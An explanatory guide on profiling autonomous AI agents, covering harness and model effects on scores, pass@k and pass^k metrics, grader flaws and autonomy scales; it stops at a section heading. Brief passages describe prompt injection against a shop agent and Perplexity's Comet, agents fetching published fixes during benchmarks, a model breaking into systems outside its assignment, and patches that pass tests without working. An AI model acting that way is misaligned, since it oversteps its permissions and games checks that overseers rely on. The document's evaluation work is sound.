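# How to Profile the Capabilities and Failure Modes of Autonomous AI Agents

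## What an AI agent is and what a profile of one records

An autonomous AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act towards a goal over many steps. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness (some engineers say scaffold), turns part of that output into actions, such as opening a file, searching a database or paying a bill, and feeds the results back to the model. The word "agent" is older than this technology. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions going back to 1995 and arrives at the notion of a system that pursues goals with limited outside control.

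A profile describes how an agent performs under stated conditions: what it achieves, how much that varies from one attempt to the next, how it fails and how badly. Profiling is urgent because people now connect agents to real accounts, files and money. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's report that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up its assistant Muse within six weeks of launch, and that users frequently connected their email and calendars. A chatbot's bad advice usually does damage only if somebody follows it, but an agent may send an email or empty a folder before anybody looks, and some of those actions can't be reversed.

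### One refund, step by step

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to answer customers, and a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The harness assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will read. It contains the shop's standing instructions, its returns policy, a list of tools with a line on what each one does, and the customer's message. The model outputs a structured request to look up her orders, but nothing has happened yet in the shop's systems. The model only writes requests, as The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* explains, and the harness carries them out or refuses them. Here the harness checks that the agent may read the order database, runs the lookup, and adds the result to the conversation. The result lists one kettle, priced at £38 and delivered six days ago.

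The harness then calls the model again with everything so far. This time the model writes a message asking the customer whether she wants the money back on her original card, and she says yes. On the next pass the model requests the refund tool, with the order number and the sum. The harness checks the sum against the shop's limit for refunds made without a member of staff (say £100), makes the payment and adds the confirmation to the record. On the last pass the model writes a goodbye and requests no tool, which the harness treats as the signal to stop. If the model had kept repeating steps without finishing, a cap on steps or spending would have ended the run.

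*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop. At step t, the environment (the order database, the payment system, the customer) is in some state e_t and emits a raw signal x_t. The harness turns the signal into an observation o_t and builds a context c_t from the goal, the observations so far and any memory it has kept. Given c_t, the model produces a proposal y_t. The harness turns an approved proposal into an action a_t, and the environment moves to a new state e_{t+1}, with probabilities that depend on e_t and a_t. The notation usefully separates the proposal y_t from the action a_t, since a model can propose a £3,800 refund that the harness blocks, and a badly built harness can turn a sensible proposal into the wrong action.

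### Why a score belongs to a configuration

The refund example has six parts. The model produces the text, and the harness runs the loop. The tools are the order lookup and the refund function. Memory is whatever the harness carries from one step or conversation to the next. Permissions determine what the agent may do without asking, and the environment is everything it acts on. Memory and permissions are usually part of the harness, but a shop can change either one without changing the rest, so a profile should list them separately. A configuration is one combination of these six parts, and changing any part creates a different configuration to measure.

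The most dramatic case involves memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them) made of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces a poor result to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once the record grew long. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested a later model both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chose to write, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning. Both figures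 are sound. The lower one comes from a bare interface that is the same for every company's model, and the higher one from memory features that OpenAI designed for its own. Quoting either figure simply as "Astra's score" omits the harness, which accounts for the gap of 37 percentage points.

An agent's permissions can change what a test measures. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave coding agents real faults from public software projects to repair. The agents could reach the web in early attempts, and in 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, they fetched the published fix from the project's own site. This meant the test was measuring search instead of repair, so Liu and Han discarded those results and cut the network connection.

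The computer an agent runs on also affects its score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers held the model, harness and tasks fixed and varied only the machine resources. The success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than with strict limits. The gain came partly from fewer crashes and partly from solutions that only work with a lot of memory.

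The effect of the harness as a whole is more contested. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a set of software tasks in one standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that in a comparison called Claw-SWE-Bench, the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points, nearly as much as the choice of model. By contrast, Koc and colleagues ran twelve models through five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks and found that the harness mattered far less than the model. Among the eleven models that ran in all five harnesses, the model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the harness for 0.36%. Some of those models were very weak, which inflates the model's share. Among the five strongest, the model accounted for 65.6% and the harness for 16.5%.

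Liu and Han have a good explanation for part of the disagreement. Most comparisons tried each pairing of model and harness only once, so nobody could separate the effect of the harness from ordinary variation between runs. On 45 hard tasks, they found that swapping the harness changed the result on about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning an unchanged configuration. They also point out that one harness in the Claw-SWE-Bench comparison scored 19.1% or 73.4% depending on how thoroughly the testers had connected it to the benchmark, so the 27.4 points partly reflect how well the harnesses were connected. Some harness effects did hold up under their check, but the direction depended on the model. The harness OpenCode trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another. A tester therefore can't ignore the harness or apply a fixed correction for it, and has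 to name both the model and the harness.

The combination of model and harness also affects how an agent misbehaves. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports a preliminary OpenAI result from a single evaluation, in which a model's tendency to break into systems outside its assignment fell more than 100-fold when it ran with a production harness and instructions instead of a research set-up.

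### Runs, traces, graders and failure modes

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from receiving the instruction to stopping. A trace is the full record, in order, of what the agent read, wrote and did during the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a trace a "transcript". Traces are long, and *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes testers generating thousands of them, each equivalent to dozens of pages.

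A grader, which may be a program, a person or another language model, decides whether a run succeeded. It has to check more than the agent's own account. At the end of the kettle conversation, the agent writes that the refund is on its way, but the run is graded on whether the payment system has a record of a £38 refund.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark built on this principle, with a second language model playing the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more, and she wants to hear both sums. A program passes the run if the only change to the database is the bottle's return, refunded to the right card, and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. This check is fast and objective, but Yao and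 colleagues concede that an agent could still pass if it made the return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy requires. Somebody reading the trace would catch that violation.

A failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong that testers can describe, recognise and count. One example is returning goods without confirmation. Another is telling the customer that the money is on its way after the payment tool has returned an error. Zhang and colleagues distinguish finishing properly from succeeding, which helps with the counting. A run can end cleanly with the task unsolved, or crash just after the refund has gone through, and the two need different repairs.

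### Counting successes

Language models produce somewhat different output each time, so one run per task is thin evidence. Suppose the shop tries its agent three times on each of four tasks, with these invented results:

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | At least one pass | All three pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refund | pass | pass | pass | yes | yes |
| Request outside the returns period | pass | fail | pass | yes | no |
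| Order paid for with two cards | fail | fail | pass | yes | no |
| Order bought as a gift | fail | fail | fail | no | no |

Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, here 6 of 12, or 50%. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and here pass@3 is 75%. Pass^k is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed, and here pass^3 is 25%. Which measure matters depends on the job. Pass@3 is useful to a programmer who can test three candidate repairs and keep the one that works, but not to a shop issuing refunds, because it can't issue a refund three times and keep the best one.

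Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this sort of work and gave formulas for estimating both pass^k and pass@k from any number of runs. If c of a task's n runs succeed, its pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k) and its pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Both are then averaged over tasks. For the table above, pass^2 is 33% and pass@2 is 67%.

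People often estimate an agent's chance of repeated success by multiplying its single-run success rate by itself. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time would succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time. This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent, but real tasks vary in difficulty. In the tests by Koc and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 62.5%, averaged over harnesses and effort settings. Multiplying would predict a pass^3 of 24% and a pass@3 of 95%, but the measured values were 48.8% and 75.1%. Astra passed about half the tasks in all three runs, failed about a quarter in all three, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying can help with the tasks that had mixed results, but it probably does little for those that failed all three times.

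### What goes into a profile

A leaderboard ranks agents by one number each. Some do it carefully: Terminal-Bench lists harness and model in separate columns and prints a margin of error, so a reader can see GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in one harness and 78.2% in another. A buyer still cannot learn from it which jobs fail, whether the same ones fail every time, or what happens when they do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who propose a performance profile of twelve metrics, make the same complaint about average accuracy. Two agents with equal averages may differ completely, if one fails on a known kind of task and the other at random, or if one makes formatting errors and the other deletes files. (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "agentic profiles" are something else, ratings of how autonomous or general a system is.)

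So a profile needs success rates by kind of task. In the table above, the useful finding is that gift orders always fail. A profile also needs the variation between runs, for single tasks and for the total. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 traces and found that a pass@1 computed from one run per task moved by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, which is more than many published improvements.

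A profile also needs to record how an agent fails, because a pass rate alone can mislead readers about this. In one task from Koc and colleagues, the agent must choose a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support the choice. Only 152 of 531 runs (28.6%) passed, although 522 picked the right restaurant. In 331 runs, the only failure was not naming the sources properly. A reader who saw only the pass rate would wrongly conclude that agents are bad at choosing restaurants.

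A profile needs to record the severity of failures separately. Of the 26,151 runs in the same study that met every correctness requirement, 2,589 broke a safety requirement, such as keeping private information out of an email. The pass rate counts a leak of that kind and a missing file name each as one failure. Models also rank differently on safety than on pass rate. Gemini 4 Carbon had the fourth-highest pass rate of twelve models but broke a safety requirement in 20.6% of runs, compared with 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures count broken rules and are only a rough guide to harm, because agents can break several of the most commonly broken rules just by leaving something out of an answer.

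Finally, a profile records the test conditions: the versions of the model and harness, the tools, memory settings and permissions, the machine, the limits on time and spending, the grader, and the date. The date matters because harnesses change quickly. Popular ones have more than two releases a day, according to a count that Liu and Han cite, so a configuration tested in the spring may no longer exist by the summer.

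A short profile of the shop's agent might read as follows, again with invented figures. In November, the agent went through 200 simulated conversations five times each, with refunds capped at £100. It settled 97% of plain returns, nearly always with the same result in all five runs, but only 60% of orders paid for partly by voucher. Its usual mistake with those orders was to refund the whole sum to the card, which the shop can correct. In 3 of the 1,000 runs, it sent the money to a different customer.

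## How agents differ from people, from conventional software and from one another

The owners of the online shop already have ways to vet a new clerk and a new payroll program. The clerk has qualifications, works a trial month and answers to a manager. The payroll program has a specification, and its developers test it before each release. Each routine relies on assumptions that don't hold for agents, even though an agent is software that does the clerk's job.

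Stan Franklin and Art Graesser distinguished agents from ordinary programs in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1997). In their definition, as quoted by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. Payroll software doesn't meet this definition, because the payslips it prints don't normally change what it reads next. A thermostat does, so the definition also covers systems that don't need profiling. Today's agents are hard to test because they work towards goals without anybody having specified their behaviour in advance, a property included in another definition that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected, from Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI (2023).

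| Property | Person | Conventional program | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of behaviour | Upbringing, training, a job description | Rules that programmers wrote | Model training, prompts and tools |
| Repetition | Varies, and remembers the last attempt | Same result from the same input and state | Varies even from an identical start |
| Errors | More common on harder work | Wherever the code has a fault | More common on harder work, with gaps on easy work |
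| Instructions and data | Usually tells a manager's order from a stranger's letter | Separate, unless a bug mixes them | Both arrive as text in one prompt |
| Memory and identity | Continuous | Fixed by the version | Whatever the harness carries over; any part may change |
| Copies | None | Identical | Identical, flaws included |
| Accountability | Can lose a job or a licence | Maker and operator answer for it | Maker and operator answer for it, often with an unclear split |

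### Why a passed test suite does not certify an agent

A payroll test might check the net pay of 50 imaginary employees. Developers can extend the result to thousands of real ones because they can read the code and see that the same few lines handle everybody. Nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights to find out how it will treat a gift order paid for by voucher. Two hundred successful conversations with an agent are therefore good evidence only about similar conversations. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, add that even a large sample becomes outdated, because tests before deployment capture only a snapshot of the possible situations and the environment keeps changing.

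A conventional program that passed a test yesterday should pass it today, and engineers treat any variation as a bug. Models normally choose each piece of text at random, favoring the likelier options, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model that supported it, which should remove the randomness, but repeated runs still gave different results. They point to rounding as a cause, because computers can get slightly different sums when they add the same numbers in a different order, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. A single pass shows that an agent can do a task, but a tester can't infer from it that the agent will succeed again.

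Testers can also infer very little from an agent's good results on honest documents about how it will handle deceptive ones, because the agent's model receives instructions and data mixed together. Once a tester has checked that the payroll program treats an employee's name as a name, no ordinary name will change the tax rate. In the shop's agent, the returns policy and the customer's message reach the model as one stretch of text, so a customer could attempt prompt injection by writing that the refund limit no longer applies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, describes how security researchers got Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, to treat text on malicious web pages as commands.

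### Why a passed exam does not license an agent

A pharmacist's exam covers a tiny part of the job. Examiners accept this because human abilities tend to go together, and somebody who can work out a difficult dosage can almost certainly read a label. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same holds for 32 language models from 2020 to 2023. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and small editing jobs. The researchers scored each item's difficulty as the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail it, and calibrated the scores against human participants. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and adding two numbers of more than about 20 digits scores 99.

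Zhou and colleagues found that models succeeded less often on tasks that people find harder, and the correlation was high for nearly every combination of model and task. But with few exceptions, such as GPT-4 on easy science questions, the models made mistakes on even the easiest tasks. None of the LLaMA models reached a 60% success rate at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items, so it wasn't much safer on simple work.

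Newer models show the same unevenness in both directions. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares people and models on Dutch word puzzles, with three human judgments for each item. Models generally did better on items that more people got right. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three people missed, and the researchers who reviewed those items found no single explanation. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports the opposite. On 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5, a strong coding model, scored 3.5%. Both models now have successors that may do better, but Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that the top models of November 2026 still miss some elementary questions on some attempts.

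*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) defines two useful measures of the mismatch. The savant rate is the share of the hardest third of items, by human standards, that more than 90% of models solve. The brittleness rate is the share of the easiest third that fewer than half the models solve. A tester could adapt both to a single agent by asking staff to rank the shop's tasks by difficulty and then looking for failures among the easiest. Nearly all this evidence comes from models answering single questions, and researchers tend to pick puzzles that models fail, so ordinary office work may contain fewer such gaps. But a tester can't assume there are none, because an agent that handles the voucher calculation correctly may still misread the order number.

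A licence also assumes that its holder will usually notice when a case is beyond them. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts and models predicted the results of scientific experiments and rated their confidence. Only the experts were more accurate when they were more confident. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam and rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10. They identified the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring hurt their performance most on problems they had rated easy.

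Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate much better than older models' did. They also found progress in how well models tell their individual successes from their failures on customer-service tasks, but little or none on GAIA, a benchmark of web and file research. The shop therefore can't yet count on its agent to ask for help at the right moment.

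### Memory, copies and blame

A pharmacist builds on last month's experience, while an agent may start every conversation with no memory of the previous one. It is also unclear when a change turns one agent into a different agent, a question Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise but leave open. The question matters to buyers because 9 of the 30 products in the index let customers choose among models from several providers, so one product name can cover several quite different configurations.

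Every copy of an agent has the same flaws, which is not true of people trained for the same job. Suppose that 2% of trained clerks would send a gift refund to the wrong person. Among 1,000 clerks, about 20 would do so, and a colleague would probably notice. If an agent has this flaw, all 1,000 copies of it do too, so a second copy is a poor choice to check the first one's work. Different models may also share flaws. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) identifies 15 exam questions that all 60 models got wrong, though ambiguous wording was partly to blame. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, while over 80% of people found them. The models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed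 with people, although the two comparisons used somewhat different measures.

Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all 30 products ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A fault in one of these families could therefore appear in many products. This also helps testers, because a flaw found in one model is worth looking for in every product built on it.

Finally, agents lack personal accountability. A careless pharmacist can lose their career, which keeps most pharmacists careful long after they pass their exams. An agent has no career to lose, and its training may have rewarded something other than careful work. Companies face the penalties instead. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal confirmed that a company was liable for what its chatbot told a customer. When several companies contribute to one agent, it's harder to decide who should have prevented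 a mistake. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot can't foresee every way customers will use its tool for building business agents, and those customers can't inspect the underlying model.

### Three ways of approaching the problem

Agents are much easier to experiment on than people. A person who sits the same exam twice remembers it, but a tester can reset an agent and repeat a task as often as the budget allows. The tester can also change one word of the instructions, or make one tool fail on purpose, and keep a full trace of what follows. This control is imperfect because live websites change, a provider may update its model, and the rounding problem makes each rerun a new sample of the agent's behaviour rather than an exact replay.

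In *Machine Behaviour* (2019), Iyad Rahwan and colleagues argued that researchers should study machines somewhat as biologists study animals, by observing and experimenting on them in the settings where they operate. They reasoned that a machine's behaviour depends on its training data, its surroundings and the people and machines it meets, as well as on its design. The approach assumes very little in advance, so it's good at finding failures that nobody thought to specify. But a manager would need more than this approach to judge whether an agent is good enough to use.

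Managers can treat an agent like an employee when judging the quality of its work and deciding how much authority to grant it. The research group Epoch AI, for instance, has graded models by the standard it expects of its own staff. The analogy is useful because much of an agent's work is too open-ended for a specification, and organisations have long delegated such work to fallible people, using trial periods, spending limits and spot checks. It fails when managers assume, without noticing, that the same tasks are hard for agents and people, or that an agent has a person's memory and motives.

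Comparing agents to people can also be self-serving. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch web pages, and uses this to defend ignoring robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors to a website should not access. Amazon took a different view of Perplexity's browser, Comet, and threatened legal action because it didn't identify itself as an agent.

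The strictest option is to certify agents like parts of an aircraft or a reactor. Rabanser and colleagues favour borrowing from these fields, where regulators look past average performance and ask how bad the rare failures are. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. It makes sense to ask about rare failures when an agent can move money or delete records, but the methods for assessing them aren't ready. Flehmig and colleagues cite the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which suggests that current methods can't adequately reduce the risks of highly autonomous systems.

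Showing that an agent rarely fails badly also takes many runs. If an agent fails badly with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a bad failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below some limit, a tester needs n to be about 3 divided by that limit, with no bad failures. For a limit of one in 100,000, that means about 300,000 runs, all on tasks that resemble the agent's real work. Any change to the configuration puts the result in doubt.

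A tester will probably need something from each approach. Experiments on behaviour find the failure modes, and comparison with a competent employee shows whether the ordinary work is good enough. A certification-style limit makes sense for the few failures the shop couldn't tolerate. If testing can't establish that the agent stays within that limit, the shop can remove the permission that makes the failure possible.

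### The objection that people are inconsistent too

People make erratic mistakes too. Doctors sometimes disagree with their own earlier reading of a scan, and the people who solved the Dutch puzzles didn't always agree either. It would be unfair to expect perfection from an agent when no clerk achieves it. If clerks handle 95% of refunds correctly and the agent handles 97%, the shop has a reason to prefer the agent. A profile should therefore include a human baseline wherever somebody can measure one.

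But the objection covers only how often mistakes happen. Offices have developed checks for the mistakes people make, such as second signatures on large payments and extra review for hard cases. These checks work because people's mistakes cluster on hard cases and because the second signatory tends to have different blind spots from the first. An agent's errors cluster less on hard cases, and a second agent is more likely to share the first one's blind spots. Human checkers don't fully solve this problem, since Zhou and colleagues found that people supervising models often overlooked the models' errors. So an agent that is right 97% of the time may still need more checking than clerks who are right 95% of the time, depending on which cases it gets wrong.

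### Four dimensions of agents

Agents also differ from one another, so a chess program and a driverless taxi need very different tests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems on four dimensions, including autonomy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, graded on a scale adapted from the one car engineers use for automated driving. Goal complexity is how elaborate an aim the system can pursue, and generality is how many kinds of task it can handle. In the table below, the principal is the person or organisation for whom the system acts.

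| Grade | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates a single task | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as one game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks |
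| 3 | Does most tasks; needs input for critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Also sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | All domains of human thought |

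The remaining dimension, efficacy, is the power to change the environment. Its grade depends on how much the system can alter (nothing, a little, a good deal or almost everything) and where it acts (in a simulation, in the real world through human intermediaries, or directly on physical things). A system that only observes gets E.0 in any setting. For other systems, the grade starts at E.1 for small effects in a simulation and rises by one with each step up on either scale, to E.5 for near-total control of a physical environment.

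Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then grade four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, chooses its moves alone, but people start and end its games, and it can't affect anything outside the board. ChatGPT-3.5 handles many subjects but influences the world only through what its readers do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets higher grades on three dimensions, partly because it reasons better and partly because its tools let it operate a computer. Waymo's car has a narrow job but works in traffic, where it can't undo a mistake.

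An agent graded high on generality needs testing on a wide range of tasks, and one graded high on efficacy needs close attention to the severity of its failures. Like scores, the grades apply to a specific configuration of an agent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for regularly reassessing them for each deployment.

However, none of the scheme's three environments fits where most current agents work. The shop's agent, for example, pays refunds itself, so it isn't acting through human intermediaries. The money is real, so the agent isn't in a simulation, and it touches no physical object. Researchers also don't agree on the dimensions themselves. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses five, including the ability to learn and to stay consistent over time.

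### Levels of autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by what is left for the user to do. They illustrate every level with the same agent, using the same model and tools, and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

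At level 1, the user is an operator who plans and carries out the research, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for preferences and advice, and the user can comment but can't take over. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it needs a password or permission for a consequential step. At level 5, the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

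Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice developers make, so a very capable agent can have little of it if it must ask before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. The shop can therefore reduce risk by taking away a tool, which lowers the agent's agency, or by requiring approval to use it, which lowers its autonomy.

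"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes measuring autonomy with an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The experiment is useful, but it seems to measure capability rather than autonomy as the paper defines it, because the result depends on how much help the agent needs. A developer could still require an agent to get approvals it doesn't need. Lowering the threshold could also raise an agent's level without any change to the agent. A profile could report the agent's success rate for each amount of human help instead of a single level.

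Feng and colleagues also suggest certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one set of technical specifications in one environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing either. This suits agents better than a lifelong licence, although someone would have to decide which changes are too minor to require renewal.

### What developers disclose

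The latest AI Agent Index shows how much of this information a buyer can find. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of 30 products as they stood at the end of 2025, using public documents and correspondence with the companies. They ran no tests of their own. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were empty. For 25 products they found no internal safety results, and for 23 no information about testing by outsiders. Nine reported scores on capability benchmarks. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts two.)

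An empty entry means that the researchers found nothing public, and the company may have done tests it didn't publish. All the companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of them sent substantive comments. A buyer would have to repeat much of whatever testing was done.

The index also applies the levels of Feng and colleagues to real products. Chat assistants are mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Business agents are at level 1 or 2 during design and often at 3 to 5 once they are running. The same chat window may answer questions at level 1 and act on websites at level 4, and users may not realise which they have asked for. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over, and some hesitated to type a request because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do.

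### Where the scales break

The grades are ordinal, which means that they rank systems without measuring how far apart they are, so adding them up is meaningless. Waymo's four grades total 14 and Claude's total 13, but Claude would lead by 15 to 14 if the step from related tasks (generality 2) to several different domains (generality 3) counted for three points instead of one. That step is arguably bigger than most, and the definitions don't rule out such a weighting. The efficacy grade has the same weakness, because it treats leaving a simulation as equal to a step up in impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the weights may need adjusting and offer the grades as rough guides.

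Autonomy scales are also hard to map onto one another. Staufer and colleagues equate grade 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale with level 2 on Feng's. At grade 3 the system does most of the work and needs input on critical decisions, while at level 2 the user and agent share the planning and the work. A tester would want to examine different things in each arrangement.

An agent's autonomy depends on how it is deployed as well as on the system itself. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, but a business can set them to start automatically and act without approval. Without changing its agent, the shop could lower the refund limit from £100 to zero, so that staff approve every refund, or raise it to £5,000, so that they approve almost none. Finding out how much freedom users give an agent in practice requires records of its use.

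A profile is more useful if it spells out the arrangements that a level summarizes. For the shop, it would state which payments need approval, who approves them, what that person sees before deciding, and how to stop a run halfway through. A way to stop a run can't be taken for granted, since 4 of the 30 products in the index could act on their own and had no documented way to stop them.

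## Task benchmarks and how they are graded

When a buyer finds test results for an agent, the results are usually benchmark scores. A score depends on the tasks, the environment the agent works in, the harness, and the grader. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, the tasks are problems that users reported in public software projects and that human programmers have since fixed.

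One task comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, whose curve-fitting function failed when some of the data was missing. The tester starts a fresh copy of the code from before the fix, and the harness gives the agent the user's bug report. After the agent has read and edited the code, the grader runs the project's own tests on it. If the tests pass, the task counts as solved, and the agent's score is the share of tasks it solved.

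*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the grader in this case passed a patch that doesn't work. The test blanks out the same rows in both data columns, x and y. An IBM agent's patch removes the gaps from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then differ in length. That passes the test, but a user with gaps in only one column gets an error instead of a curve.

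The environment and the harness can also cause problems. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks and examined the traces from three of them. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had encountered at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though the obstacle may not have caused the failure. They also found that the harness contradicted the task instructions in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. The task instructions call for a blank answer if the agent can't find the information, while the harness's instructions called for an answer plus a separate flag. Some models wrote a sentence explaining why they had no answer, which the grader marked as wrong.

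### What graders get wrong

| Grader | How it decides | Typical wrong pass | Typical wrong fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on code | Runs the agent's program on chosen inputs | A fault that no test covers | A valid solution unlike the human one |
| State check | Compares the final database, files or web page with the expected one | The right result by a forbidden route | A valid result that the designers didn't foresee |
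| Text match | Looks for expected words in the answer | An answer that lists every possibility | The right answer in other words |
| LLM judge with a rubric | A model checks the work against written criteria | A plausible wrong answer | Good work that the model misreads |
| Expert opinion | A professional reviews the work or picks the better of two pieces | A fault that the expert misses | Good work in a style the expert dislikes |

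Tests on code are quick and repeatable, but they only cover the cases their writers thought of. KernelBench tests programs meant to run fast on graphics chips by trying each one on random numbers, always with the data in the same shape and memory layout. Zhu and colleagues added tests for other cases and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in public projects to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well.

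A state check depends on the environment staying the same. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, checks some results by looking for particular elements on live web pages. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined it, changes to websites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, and one agent's score on the browser tasks was 28 points too low.

LLM judges can read free-form answers, which makes them attractive for grading office work, but they sometimes accept wrong ones. A task in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The right answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes plus 8, which is 53, and the judge marked it correct.

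Grading by expert preference suits work with no single right answer. In GDPval, professionals compare models' work with people's work across 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. However, a preference only shows which of two reports an expert would rather have, and both may be too poor to send to a client.

### ShellBench, from ten million requests to 100 tasks

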